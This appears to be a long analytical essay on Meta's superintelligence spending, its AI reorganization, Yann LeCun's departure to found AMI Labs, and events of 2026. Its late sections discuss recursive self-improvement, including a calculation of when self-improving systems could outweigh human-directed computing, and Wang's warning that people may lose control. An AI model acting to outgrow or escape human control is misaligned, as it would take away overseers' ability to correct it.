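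His other remarks suggest that Meta would lose less by being late. On the October call he said the company that was best at a given capability would get much of the value from it, but he doubted that any one company would be best at all of them. If so, Meta would lose some markets by being late, but not all of them. He also guessed that Meta had the best record of any company at taking a product people love and getting it to billions of people, which would make being second less harmful to Meta than to most companies.

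Meta could also pay to use a superintelligence built by another company. Most businesses that use advanced AI pay a laboratory for each use of its model, and Meta could do the same for its assistant and advertising. It was already willing to depend on a competitor for computing capacity, since Storyboard18's *Meta forecasts up to $135 billion capex for 2026* (2026) lists Google's parent, Alphabet, among Meta's suppliers. Zuckerberg's fallback of selling model access depends on other companies being content to rent from Meta, so it is a little odd to treat renting from others as a disaster.

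A rival might, however, keep its best model for itself or charge Meta most of what the model was worth. Those risks are serious if only one company has superintelligence but much smaller if three do, because any of the three that refused would lose Meta's business to the others. So the lasting advantage and the difficulty of buying access both depend on how many companies reach superintelligence at about the same time. Zuckerberg's doubt that anyone would be best at everything suggests that he expected several, which would put *L* well below $1 trillion. *L* could still be big enough, but at $300 billion he would need to think there was a one-in-four chance.

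### If LeCun was right

Zuckerberg did not mention a method in any of these statements about dates, but Meta was more committed to one approach than they suggested. Elsewhere in the July interview, he told Lessin that reinforcement learning offered a way to "convert very large amounts of capital into a better and better service", and that this was why Meta was "basically all in". Developers had used reinforcement learning to turn LLMs into reasoning models, and LeCun had advised using it as little as possible.

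Someone who accepted all of LeCun's case would reject acting as if superintelligence were near. If LLMs can never reach superintelligence and world models need about a decade, the chance of superintelligence by 2028 is close to zero, and no plausible value of *L* makes up for that. LeCun's claim about LLMs has no date attached, but it implies a timeline when combined with his estimate for world models.

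But Zuckerberg could have thought LeCun was probably right about LLMs and still had reason to order the chips. Suppose he gave LeCun an 85% chance of being right, and gave superintelligence by 2028 a two-thirds chance if LeCun was wrong. Then *p* would be 10%, just above the 9% threshold. If he had lowered the two-thirds chance to one-third, *p* would be 5% and he should have held back.

The formula also assumes that having the computers is enough to prevent the loss. If the chance of that is *m*, the condition becomes *p* × *m* > *C* / (*C* + *L*). With *m* at one-third, *p* has to be at least 27% instead of 9%. There are two good reasons to put *m* below one. Superintelligence might come early through some method other than LLMs, in which case Meta would own suitable chips but employ the wrong experts. Or it might come through LLMs and Meta might still fail to build it. If Andrew Bosworth's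 later account is correct, Llama 4 failed mainly for lack of research into the right techniques, which more chips would not have supplied.

Zuckerberg's hiring was a sensible response to the danger that Meta would fail at LLMs. Keeping a strong team working on alternatives was the obvious insurance against a different method proving better, and it costs very little next to $200 billion of data centres. Meta still had such a team. heise online's *Mark Zuckerberg considers "bursting of the AI bubble" possible* contrasted the American team's "undefined superintelligence" with the advanced machine intelligence that Meta's researchers in Paris were pursuing. By Zuckerberg's own reasoning, LeCun's research deserved generous funding even if it would probably fail.

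### Who could afford the bet

A bet with an excellent average return is still a bad one for anyone whom a loss would ruin. Zuckerberg recognized this. In Molla's *Zuckerberg*, he says the risk lies in not being aggressive enough, "at least for a company like Meta". Lazarus (2025), in *It's not just Sam Altman warning about an AI bubble*, reports that he contrasted Meta with OpenAI and Anthropic, which had to keep raising money and might one day be unable to. "We're not at risk of going out of business," he said of Meta, as quoted in Windows Central's *Mark Zuckerberg prefers "misspending a couple of hundred billion"*.

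He was right about this, and the bet was much more reasonable for Meta than for a start-up. At the end of September 2025, Meta had $44.4 billion in cash and securities against $28.8 billion of debt, and it had generated $10.6 billion of free cash flow (what remains after running costs and capital expenditure) in the quarter. His statement to Lessin that Meta could "basically" fund all its data centres from cash flow proved less accurate. By October, Li was describing a joint venture with the investment firm Blue Owl that brought in outside money for a data centre in Louisiana. *Zuckerberg’s AI vision collides with Meta’s $135bn spending reality* (Randall, 2026) reported in August 2026 that free cash flow had fallen 91%.

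### The shares fall

Meta's shares closed down 11.3% the day after the October call, their biggest one-day fall in three years, according to RTHK's *Wall Street indexes fall as Meta, Microsoft drag* (2025). Revenue had risen 26%. A large one-off tax charge had cut net income to $2.7 billion from what would have been $18.6 billion, but the charge used no cash, and the press mostly blamed AI spending for the fall in the shares. Li had raised the bottom of the 2025 capital expenditure forecast and said that spending growth in 2026 would be "notably larger".

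Investors did not object to AI spending in general. Alphabet raised its spending forecast on the same day, to $91–93 billion from $85 billion, and promised a significant increase in 2026. Its shares rose 5% in after-hours trading, Fortune (2025) reported. Revenue from Alphabet's cloud business, which rents computers to other companies, had grown 34% to $15.2 billion in the quarter, so investors could see what its machines would earn if superintelligence never came. Zuckerberg said Meta had not started a business like that, which left its investors relying on his assurance that advertising would absorb the surplus capacity.

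Jason Helfstein, an analyst at the investment bank Oppenheimer, downgraded the stock. In *Oppenheimer downgrades Meta on AI spending concerns* (2025), he objected to heavy investment in superintelligence "despite unknown revenue opportunity" and compared it to Meta's spending on the metaverse in 2021 and 2022. That period included the stock's last bigger fall, of 24.56% in October 2022, according to Dow Jones Newswires' *Meta Platforms Down Over 12%, on Pace for Largest Percent Decrease* (2025). In terms of the formula, Helfstein doubted *L*, because he saw no particular revenue that Meta would lose by being late.

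The fall is poor evidence about when investors expected superintelligence. They might have thought that it was far off, that it was near but another company would probably build it, or that Meta would probably build it soon but not profit much from it. The fall also put less pressure on Zuckerberg than it would have on most chief executives, because he had founder control of the company, as Siegler pointed out in July.

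The market's reaction also varied. In January 2026 Meta forecast far higher spending and its shares jumped, helped by strong advertising growth. In April it raised the forecast again and the shares lost roughly 9% in a day, even though revenue had grown 33%, the fastest rate since 2021. On the October 2025 call, Doug Anmuth of JPMorgan had told Zuckerberg and Li that he appreciated "the strategy to front load capacity for Superintelligence", but according to *Meta's Drop Is Historic* (2026), he downgraded the stock after the April results.

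## Reorganization and departures, August 2025 to January 2026

On 19 August 2025, about three weeks after Zuckerberg's letter, Alexandr Wang sent staff a memo dividing Meta Superintelligence Labs into four groups. According to ETCentric's *Meta Superintelligence Labs Continues to Restructure Groups*, he wrote that "superintelligence is coming" and that, to take it seriously, Meta had to organize around research, products and infrastructure. Zuckerberg had described superintelligence as "coming into sight" in June and "now in sight" in July. Like Zuckerberg, Wang gave no date. LeCun could have agreed that superintelligence was coming, since he also thought machines would eventually surpass people.

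| Group | Who led it | Its job | Job cuts in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TBD Lab | Wang | Training large language models, including Llama | No |
| FAIR | Rob Fergus, with LeCun heading long-term research | Exploratory research | Yes |
| Products and Applied Research | Nat Friedman | Turning research and models into consumer products | Yes |
| MSL Infra | Aparna Ramani | Building the infrastructure for AI | Yes |

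LeCun could not have agreed with the job Wang gave TBD Lab, because he had been saying for years that LLMs could not reach superintelligence. The Verge's *What's really happening with the hires at Meta Superintelligence Labs* quotes Wang's description of the lab as "a small team focused on training and scaling large models to achieve superintelligence". Its work would cover pre-training, in which an LLM learns to predict text, then reasoning and post-training, which refine the model. Wang left some room for "new directions such as an omni model", which usually means one model that handles text, images and sound, but the plan was clearly to reach superintelligence with LLMs or their close descendants. Wang's description included the method, which Zuckerberg had left out when he talked about dates that summer.

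Analysts told Fortune (2025) that shareholders were waiting for better products that would hold people's attention and sell more ads. Superintelligent models, if they ever arrived, would only be a means to that end, the analysts said. Investors therefore didn't need to believe that TBD Lab would reach its goal.

FAIR seemed fairly secure in August. It was one of the four groups, LeCun had a defined role in it, and Storyboard18 reported that Meta planned no job cuts as part of the reorganization. Around the same time, Wang posted on X that Meta was "truly only investing more and more" in the division. The Verge, however, thought Meta had been giving FAIR a lower priority for months. This was also the fourth restructuring of Meta's AI work in six months, as Huang reported in *Meta Plans Fourth Restructuring of AI Efforts in Six Months*, so it was unclear whether any arrangement would last long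 enough for a research programme that needed ten years.

### Reporting to Wang

Under the new plan, most of Meta's senior AI leaders reported to Wang, including Friedman and Ramani, according to The American Bazaar. LeCun, who had reported to Chris Cox, now reported to Wang too, though he may have done so since June, when Zuckerberg put FAIR in Wang's division. Briefly's *Meta's star AI scientist Yann LeCun plans to leave for own startup* says the change "seems like a sharp rebuke of LeCun's approach to AI". The new reporting line is weak evidence of a rebuke, because Meta gave the same one to most of its senior AI leaders.

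Under Cox, LeCun and the Llama team had shared a boss who ran a product organization and had no technical theory of his own to defend. Wang ran both the whole division and TBD Lab, so he had a large say in FAIR's resources while leading the group most likely to gain from any cuts to them. He may have allocated them fairly, but if LeCun wanted more researchers or chips for world models, he now had to ask someone whose own assignment was to show that large models were enough.

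### The October cuts

On 22 October Meta confirmed that it was cutting roughly 600 AI jobs. The cuts affected FAIR, product-related AI and AI infrastructure, according to Associated Press' *Meta cutting 600 AI jobs even as it continues to hire more* (2025), while TBD Lab lost nobody and kept hiring. Meta encouraged the affected employees to apply for other jobs in the company, so the number who left may have been lower.

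Wang justified the cuts on grounds of speed, writing in a memo quoted in Bloomberg's *Meta Cutting Roughly 600 AI Jobs as Company Aims to Move Faster* (2025) that with a smaller team "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision". That is a good reason to keep a team small when it has to agree on a single enormous training run, but TBD Lab was already small. The reasoning applies less obviously to FAIR, where one former researcher remembered that people could pitch a project to a manager and just do it.

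Saving money is an even weaker explanation. If each job cost Meta $1 million a year (a hypothetical but generous figure), cutting 600 would save $600 million a year, less than 1% of the company's $72.2 billion in capital expenditure in 2025. Fortune (2025) also rejected the idea that Meta was cutting jobs because its AI investments had failed to pay off.

The total also doesn't show how badly the cuts hurt FAIR. If each of the three units had lost the same number of people, FAIR would have lost 200 of its roughly 1,000, or a fifth, but the real share could have been much smaller or larger. Meta laid off some of FAIR's senior directors, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Losing them probably did more damage than losing the same number of junior staff, because a laboratory working on ten-year problems depends on people who remember why it chose those problems.

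In the spring, former employees had complained that FAIR was losing out to commercially focused teams. By October Meta was cutting product teams as well as researchers, while protecting one research group, which worked on LLMs. "Products before research" therefore no longer describes its priorities well. Its choice of whom to protect is better evidence that Meta had committed itself to LLMs than the former employees' testimony, because the company confirmed it. It does not show that Meta singled out world models, since people who had nothing to do with them also lost their jobs.

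### LeCun announces his exit

News of LeCun's planned departure broke on 11 November, less than three weeks after the cuts. According to *Meta's star AI scientist Yann LeCun plans to leave for own startup* (Edwards, 2025), the Financial Times reported that he had told associates he would leave in the coming months and was in early talks to raise money. Smith, writing the same day, attributed the planned exit to a disagreement about the path to AGI and the role of research at Meta.

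LeCun confirmed his departure on 19 November, after what the Jamaica Gleaner (2025) called more than a week of rumours. In a friendly post, he referred to "12 wonderful years" at Meta and said his start-up would continue the research he had been doing "with colleagues at FAIR, at NYU, and beyond", as quoted in Engadget's *Meta's Chief AI Scientist is leaving the company after 12 years*. He said that pursuing the work in an independent company was "a way to maximise its broad impact", according to Capital Brief. He expected it to have uses in many industries, only some of which matched Meta's business interests, according to exchange4media's *Yann LeCun to Exit Meta After 12-Year Tenure*. This reason is sensible, since a system that could run a chemical plant might be valuable but of no use to Instagram, and it has nothing to do with whether LLMs work.

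LeCun also said that Meta would be a partner of the new company. A Meta spokesperson confirmed the departure and the partnership to Business Insider but gave no details of what the partners would do, according to Briefly's *Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, is walking away after 12 years*. Meta did not publicly contradict LeCun's account at that point, though the account contained very little that Meta could have disputed.

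### The Financial Times interview

LeCun was much blunter in an interview that the Financial Times published in early January 2026, which The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* describes in detail. He discussed Llama 4's benchmark results and Zuckerberg's loss of confidence in the GenAI organization, said that many people had already left, and predicted that many more would follow. The GenAI staff whom Zuckerberg had sidelined built LLMs. If they left, it would show that Meta had treated them badly or that other companies wanted them, not that they had come to share LeCun's doubts.

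LeCun called Wang "young" and "inexperienced". He granted that Wang learned fast and knew what he didn't know, but said he had no experience of research, of how people do it, or of "what would be attractive or repulsive to a researcher". Asked about having Wang as his boss, LeCun said that nobody should give orders to a researcher, and "certainly" not to "a researcher like me". He also said that Wang had not directed his work, according to Ngo (2026), in *AI godfather Yann LeCun calls Meta billionaire AI chief Alexandr Wang ‘inexperienced’*, so he may have been objecting to the reporting line in principle. A manager can also leave a scientist's ideas alone but still decide how many colleagues and computers he has to test them with.

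LeCun said he was sure that many people at Meta, "including perhaps Alex", would like him to stop telling the world that LLMs were "a dead end when it comes to superintelligence". He refused to stop just "because some dude thinks I'm wrong", and said his integrity as a scientist did not allow it. He was guessing at what his colleagues wanted, and did not describe an order, a threat or even a request. The guess is plausible, since Meta was paying researchers extraordinary sums to build LLMs while its most famous scientist told people not to work on them. If anyone did try to silence him, they failed, as he was still making the argument in Seoul that October.

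He said he left because staying had become "politically difficult" and Meta's new recruits were "completely LLM-pilled", meaning they had put all their faith in LLMs.

Wang replied mildly on the podcast *Core Memory* in May 2026. He called hostility between AI leaders "unfortunate" and hoped it would subside, according to Business Insider's *Alexandr Wang wants AI's feuding leaders to take a chill pill* (2026). He said he had met LeCun in India a few weeks after the interview, and that LeCun had congratulated Meta's team on Muse Spark, the model it released in April. LeCun did not respond to Business Insider's request for comment, so only Wang's word supports this account, and the criticism of Wang's management likewise comes only from LeCun. Wang also described LeCun as "very outspoken" and added, "I think everyone always knows what Yann is thinking." (Business Insider attributes the remark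 to LeCun, evidently by mistake.) He did not answer the charge that he didn't understand researchers, but he complained more generally that what people say about AI leaders is "never always correct", which could include that charge.

Others besides LeCun had doubts about Wang's background. Ars Technica's *Inside Meta's attempts to play catch-up with AI* (2026), which draws on interviews with current and former employees and with Wang's associates, reports that Wang had faced criticism over his experience, early research difficulties and Meta's internal politics. It also calls Muse Spark the company's most credible model yet. Wang may well have been inexperienced in research, as LeCun said, and still have been a reasonable choice for the job Zuckerberg had given him, which was to get a good LLM built.

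### Why he left

People have offered four main explanations for LeCun's departure, and the evidence for them comes from different places.

| Explanation | Evidence from other people | What rests on LeCun's word |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement about LLMs | Wang's description of TBD Lab's job | The recruits' total faith in LLMs, and colleagues' wish that he would keep quiet |
| Loss of authority and resources | The reporting change and the October cuts | That staying became "politically difficult" |
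| The failure of Llama 4 | Zuckerberg and Andrew Bosworth both say it led to a new approach | How far Zuckerberg lost confidence in the people involved |
| The wish to build a company | Reports of early funding talks in November | That independence would give his research more impact |

The scientific disagreement was real, but it alone is a poor explanation for why LeCun resigned when he did. He had been saying much the same about LLMs since 2022, and for more than three years he had stayed at Meta while it continued to fund his research. The disagreement does explain why he then founded a company to build world models.

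The failure of Llama 4 was a more distant cause. LeCun had almost nothing to do with the model, so its failure did not reflect on him, and he could even have hoped to benefit from it. But Zuckerberg concluded that Meta needed better LLM researchers and hired Wang to find them. Without that failure, LeCun might have continued reporting to Cox for years.

LeCun's wish to build a company is hard to separate from his other reasons for leaving Meta. Smith reported that by mid-December he was in talks that would value the start-up at roughly $3.5 billion. He did not want to run it, so he made Alex LeBrun chief executive and became executive chair, explaining that he was "too disorganized for this, and also too old". He also kept his professorship at New York University, but training large world models takes far more computing power than a university can usually offer. The company looks like a way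 to pay for research that he no longer expected Meta to support properly.

The remaining explanation, his loss of authority and resources, fits the timing best. In April, LeCun had told Fortune that the departures from FAIR were part of a "new beginning" for the laboratory. By November he had a new boss with a competing project, FAIR had lost staff, and he was leaving. The October cuts were probably not the only cause, because he was already talking to investors 20 days later, and people at that stage have usually been thinking about leaving for longer. The cuts may have confirmed a decision he had been moving towards since the summer.

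This explanation is also open to objection, because LeCun had little authority to lose. He had given up running FAIR in 2018 and had no say over Llama. He did lose a kind of protection. While he reported to Cox, he could call LLMs a dead end without affecting his own budget much, because the people he was contradicting did not control it. Once he reported to Wang, he could lose staff and chips for the same opinion. On this view, the disagreement and the reorganization both mattered.

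LeCun's account calls for some caution because his interests changed between November and January. In November he was still employed by Meta and wanted the company as a partner, so he had reason to be polite. By January he was promoting a start-up whose main selling point was that the rest of the industry had chosen the wrong method. Leaving over a disagreement about LLMs would appeal to investors more than leaving because he disliked his new boss. He gave both reasons in the same interview, which makes him somewhat more believable, since the one about his boss did not help him.

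The other resignations and layoffs do not help decide between these explanations. Joelle Pineau had cited no disagreement when she left in the spring. The FAIR directors laid off in October did not choose to leave, so their departures are evidence of Meta's priorities rather than their own views on LLMs.

### Who decides, and who was right

By January 2026, Wang ran the division, including TBD Lab, with Shengjia Zhao as its chief scientist, and nobody as prominent as LeCun remained to tell them that they were using the wrong method. Meta's accounts do not divide computing power among the four groups, but it is fairly safe to infer that most of it went to TBD Lab. Wang had assigned the lab to train and scale large models, which is among the most expensive uses of computers, and Meta protected it while cutting the other groups. FAIR still existed and may have had plenty of chips by academic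 standards, but anyone who wanted more for world models would have to persuade Wang.

None of this settled whether LeCun was right about LLMs. Wang justified the changes by the importance of superintelligence and the speed of small teams, neither of which is evidence about what LLMs can do, and LeCun's statement "I'm not wrong" is not evidence either. V-JEPA 2, the most impressive result from LeCun's programme, had shown that a model trained mostly on video could control a robot arm, but it had not ruled out that an LLM combined with other training could do the same. Llama 4's poor results were not evidence against LLMs in general, because the models that outperformed it were also LLMs.

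Meta was unusually well placed to test LLMs against JEPA models, since it employed strong teams on both sides and owned an enormous number of chips. If it had given each team the same computing budget and a set of tasks chosen in advance, the result would have depended heavily on the tasks. An LLM would have won easily at writing software, and a JEPA model might have won at picking up unfamiliar objects, so each team could have claimed that its own tasks were the ones that mattered for general intelligence. A more useful test would have measured how quickly each method improved on the other's best tasks as the budget grew. Steady gains in physical planning by LLMs trained on video would have seriously weakened LeCun's case, as would a stall in those gains have weakened Wang's if JEPA models kept improving. Such a test would have taken years and a great many chips, and Zuckerberg wanted a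 competitive model in months.

He could also have thought he didn't need an answer. Semafor's *AI ‘godfather’ LeCun slights Meta’s superintelligence chief Wang* (2026) argued that Meta had to become very good at scaling LLMs whether or not they led to superintelligence, because every large technology company now needed them, and dismissed the "superintelligence" label as marketing. It also called LeCun's view "more or less consensus", because hardly anyone still believed that bigger clusters of chips would be enough. That claim is weaker than LeCun's, which was that Meta would need a different kind of system. Wang could accept the weaker claim and reply that TBD Lab was also working on reasoning and better training.

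## Meta and LeCun after the split, 2026

In January 2026, a few weeks after LeCun left Meta, Zuckerberg told investors to expect "a big year for delivering personal superintelligence" (Lichtenberg 2026, *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*). Taken literally, this meant superintelligence within twelve months, a shorter timeline than any he had given in 2025. But Zuckerberg had never set a threshold for personal superintelligence, so Meta could claim to deliver it by releasing a good assistant. He presumably meant something like that, because in August he was still writing about superintelligence as something people would use in the future.

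### AMI Labs

LeCun's start-up, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs), announced on 10 March that it had raised $1.03 billion, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money. Meta's capital expenditure in the third quarter averaged more than $1.03 billion every three days. Cathay Capital's *Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) is Enabling the Next AI Revolution* (2026) lists Jeff Bezos's investment office among the lead investors, and Nvidia, Toyota Ventures and Eric Schmidt among the other backers. The company was less than three months old at the time, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026), and Fortune (2026) reported that it had about a dozen employees.

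AMI's investors could justify their investment without thinking that LeCun was probably right. The new money brought the company's value to about $4.5 billion. Investors who expected it to be worth $200 billion (an invented figure) if world models turned out to be the way to human-level AI would need only about a 2.3% chance of that outcome to justify the price, ignoring later dilution and the years of waiting. Zuckerberg justified his data centres in much the same way, and AMI's funding, like his spending, is weak evidence of when anyone expects human-level AI.

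AMI Labs is following the research plan LeCun had described since 2022, which is to build world models and use them for planning. On its website, the company lists industrial process control, robotics, wearable devices and healthcare among the uses, and promises open publications and open-source software. Its chief executive, Alex LeBrun, said world models could take years to move from theory to commercial use, according to gentic.news. His estimate was about when the company might have a product to sell. A model that ran a factory well would make AMI a success even if it were far from human-level AI.

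There was a little early evidence for LeCun's approach. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reported in June that preprints from LeCun's circle supported the idea behind JEPA but showed that current models were still brittle. In July, according to The Next Web, LeCun told the RAISE Summit in Paris that AMI's models could already detect physically impossible events in video. That would be a real step towards common sense about the physical world, but detecting such events is easier than acting in that world, and LeCun was describing his own product.

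AMI's tie to Meta was loose. LeCun told WIRED that he had informed Zuckerberg he could do the work "faster, cheaper, and better outside of Meta", and that Zuckerberg had replied that they could work together. eWeek's *Yann LeCun, Meta’s Former AI Chief, Launches $1B Startup*, which quotes the exchange, adds that Meta did not invest and that the two companies were still discussing a partnership. LeCun thought AMI's models might one day power the assistant in Meta's smart glasses. Such an arrangement would suit Meta, since others would pay for the research and Meta could buy the result if it worked, but Meta would have no guarantee of a good price or of getting the technology before its competitors.

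LeCun gave two slightly different accounts of why Meta had turned away from his research. He told WIRED that the company "had to basically catch up with the industry on LLMs". In July, as The Next Web paraphrased him, he said that Meta had thrown itself into catching up because it believed scale alone would deliver human-level AI. The difference matters because a company can build LLMs to catch up without holding any view about human-level AI. Zuckerberg's public statements fit the WIRED version better. In 2024 he listed abilities that AI assistants still needed, and in 2025 he said that nobody knew when superintelligence would be possible.

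LeCun also used the July event to promote Tapestry, a plan for an open model that many countries would train together. Each participant would train a copy on its own data and send only the resulting parameters to a central server, which would average them into a shared model. He wanted it partly to give people AI assistants in their own languages, and he mentioned India's 22 official ones. Much of this seems to require a language model, and LeCun had never objected to language models as products. He thought the West had no credible open platform now that Meta had stepped back from Llama. A month later Zuckerberg promised that Meta would "soon" resume releasing some open models.

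### FAIR without its founder

Some of LeCun's Meta colleagues joined him at AMI. Michael Rabbat, who co-wrote the V-JEPA 2 paper, became its vice-president for world models, and Laurent Solly, previously Meta's vice-president for Europe, became its chief operating officer. AMI has also promised to publish openly, continuing a practice LeCun insisted on when he founded FAIR.

Meta does not report FAIR's staff or computing power separately, so outsiders can't tell how much world-model research it still does. Zuckerberg's long August essay mentions Meta Superintelligence Labs but not FAIR. His example of Meta's research was new crystal structures for augmented reality glasses, which are closer to a product than to a theory of intelligence. This is thin evidence, but FAIR probably mattered less to Meta's plans than it had a year earlier. It had lost staff in October 2025 and then LeCun, its most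 famous defender, and a partnership with AMI would give Meta a reason to do less world-model research itself.

### "In the next few years"

Zuckerberg published Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone* on 10 August. In its opening paragraph, he wrote that "in the next few years" people would be able to use superintelligence to make discoveries, build businesses and improve their health. He gave this timeline without the hedges used in 2025.

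He sounded more certain, but the date was no earlier. In July 2025 he had proposed acting as if superintelligence would be ready in two to three years, or between mid-2027 and mid-2028. If "the next few years" means two to five, the window in the essay runs from 2028 to 2031. He was also describing when people would be able to use superintelligence, which could be some time after a laboratory first built it.

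The essay is largely about policy, which is a reason for caution. Zuckerberg asked governments not to delay new models and local communities to accept data centres, and both requests are easier to make if the benefits are close. He remained vague about what would count. Some of his examples, such as new drugs and inventions that nobody can yet imagine, would need extraordinary AI. In others, his agent monitors his sleep and plans recipes for him to bake with his daughter, which he said it was already doing.

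He also wrote that AI companies copy one another's innovations within months, but that even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable". In 2025, his example of an unprepared company was one that was two years late. If competitors can copy a technique in months, Meta would lose less by being late than that example implied. But nobody can build a data centre in two months, so fast copying barely weakens his case for having the computers ready.

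In 2025 Zuckerberg had offered "glimpses" of recursive self-improvement as a reason to think superintelligence was near. In the essay, he treated it as a risk Meta had to take. Once AI systems can improve themselves, he argued, any laboratory that doesn't give them substantial computing power will fall behind. But such a system might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence out of each gigawatt, and could then outweigh everyone else combined while running on a fraction of the world's computers. He proposed that Meta and others build enough computing capacity to stay competitive in self-improvement while still committing the "significant majority" of it to people's own goals.

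The remedy doesn't work with his own figure. Suppose self-improving systems get a share *s* of all computing power and get *k* times as much intelligence from each unit of it as everyone else's agents do. People direct most of the intelligence only if 1 − *s* is greater than *k* × *s*. If people get 80% of the computing power, they keep their majority only while *k* is below 4. If *k* is 100, they need more than 99%.

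Zuckerberg could reply that laboratories would pass each improvement on to the public's agents, which would keep *k* close to 1. He seems to rely on this, since he considered it most dangerous for laboratories to train powerful models and keep them for themselves. But then, while a laboratory holds back a model for safety reasons, it also weakens the balance he expects to keep people safe.

### Muse

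Meta's products were more modest than the essay. It released Muse Spark in April, and by October it also had a personal agent called Muse. On 12 October Cheeky Pint published the interview in which Zuckerberg and Wang discussed their new model, Muse Wonder. The episode summary emphasizes the model's active memory, coding and ability to work with images as well as text. The interviewer, John Collison, told them that according to third-party reports Muse might be the fastest-growing AI app yet. Such growth would be very good for Meta's business, but it is little evidence of how close Meta was to superintelligence.

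Wang said his agent spent its time buying obscure teas from farms in Taiwan and Japan. Zuckerberg's favourite use was coaching in mixed martial arts, which he said had become something like his test of the product. Cameras in his gym film him fighting, and between rounds the agent comments on his balance and hip position. It writes its own software to pull still frames from the video. Zuckerberg complained that the agent had taken 30 seconds of a 60-second break, and he kept telling it to speed itself up.

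If the advice is any good, it is hard to reconcile with LeCun's statement in July that LLMs are "completely useless" for video. Zuckerberg said Meta had trained its models on a lot of visual data, and Wang had made this a priority from the beginning. But LeCun could reasonably reply that a still frame is enough to show that a fighter has too much weight on his back leg, and that the agent doesn't need to predict how either body will move next or move a body itself. Zuckerberg also said he had done the same with OpenClaw, an agent from outside Meta, before Muse was working, so the example doesn't show that Meta was ahead of anyone.

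### A proof that nobody fully understands

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of Claude, the company's AI model. He published the proof as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A small program called the kernel checks that each step in a Lean proof follows from the ones before it.

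The next day the Lean Focused Research Organisation, the non-profit that develops Lean, said it had "full confidence" in the proof, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a separate check at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a second, independently written kernel found no errors. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter. Six kernels accepted it the following day.

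International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools matched the theorem in the code to the standard statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. This addresses the concern that the code proved a different theorem, so it is reasonable to treat the hypothesis as proved, which was not yet clear when the first reports appeared.

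Mathematicians still have to work out why it is true. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with the help of several AI systems, but it relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove. James Maynard, a Fields Medal winner, said that no human yet fully understood the argument. As of December, the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, had not decided whether to pay.

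The proof also illustrates a flaw in LeCun's argument about accumulating errors. If one line in a million had been wrong and stayed wrong, a proof of 17 million lines would have had about 17 errors. But Lean rejects faulty lines, and the model can try again.

### "Superintelligence is arriving"

Wang responded to the announcement on Sunday 22 November with a long post on X. He wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and that what people did over the next year would have great consequences, according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. As in his memo of August 2025, he gave no date. His alarm is more believable because he had little commercial reason to praise a competitor's model, but the proof is not evidence that Meta could build anything similar.

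*Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) sets out Wang's argument that the Riemann hypothesis may be the most intellectually demanding problem people have ever devised, and that AI research is much less demanding. He concluded that models are "clearly going to be intelligent enough to automate all of AI research", and will be better than people at improving themselves. He thought models did not yet greatly surpass people in every field because they lacked "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation", not intelligence.

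Wang's argument assumes that a system capable of a hard intellectual task must also be capable of every easier one. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, but chess programs never learned to do things most people find easier than chess, such as booking a plumber. Wang's argument is stronger than that comparison suggests, because models like Claude already write software and run experiments in addition to proving theorems. Still, mathematics suits them unusually well, because the proof checker Lean can check within seconds whether a step is valid, whereas testing a new idea for training models may take weeks.

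Wang's own list of remaining gaps includes experimentation, which is a large part of AI researchers' work. Suppose a project takes ten months, with four spent thinking and writing code and six spent waiting for training runs. An AI system that did the thinking and coding instantly would finish in six months, making research about 67% faster. The gain could be larger if the system chose experiments well enough to need fewer of them. But skill at number theory doesn't by itself make a model good at choosing experiments.

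The proof was also not fully automated. According to International Business Times, Alpöge directed the project towards a promising approach before Claude made advances involving some mathematics he had not mastered. An automated AI researcher would have to choose the approach itself.

Wang compared the moment to December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 model began to excel at the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard competition for school students. He had concluded then that models were already intelligent enough for most office work and lacked mainly context and practical skills. Developers took nearly two years to supply enough of both for him to call coding "nearly solved". If automated AI research follows the Riemann hypothesis after the same interval, it would arrive in late 2028. Wang did not make this forecast, and it rests on a single example, but his comparison suggests a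 delay of years rather than months.

He was less confident about what would follow. He found it hard to imagine people keeping control of "fully unconstrained" recursive self-improvement, or of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are in every field. He criticized industry colleagues for assuming that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only problem is how to build it safely.

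Jon Favreau, formerly President Obama's chief speechwriter, called the post "f—ing madness" and wanted elected officials to stop the laboratories. Wang posted a follow-up that evening (23 November in Japan). As quoted in HeadTopics' *Metaワン氏のAI超知能への警告と再帰的自己改善への懸念*, he wrote that other laboratories' leaders had said much of this before, and that his point was that "this path is not inevitable". He said he was proud that he and Zuckerberg had delayed the launch of Muse for months to put safety first. He also cited Zuckerberg's call for laboratories to devote the vast majority of their computing power to serving people instead of to recursive self-improvement.

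### Do Wang and Zuckerberg disagree?

Wang's post reads very differently from the August essay in which Zuckerberg complained that so much discussion among AI developers was "filled with doom".

| | Zuckerberg, August | Wang, November |
|---|---|---|
| Date | People will use superintelligence "in the next few years" | It is "arriving", and the next year matters greatly |
| Main danger | A few people or institutions, or a single AI system, hold too much power | People lose control of AI that improves itself |
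| Self-improvement | Give it enough computing power to stay competitive, but people get most | Hard to control if nothing constrains it; endorses Zuckerberg's call |
| What should happen | Distribute superintelligence widely and avoid slowing American companies | The whole industry should leave its "default path" |

Meta and LeCun barely disagree about dates. Wang sounded more urgent, but he meant that decisions in the next year would matter, which could be true even if superintelligence took five years.

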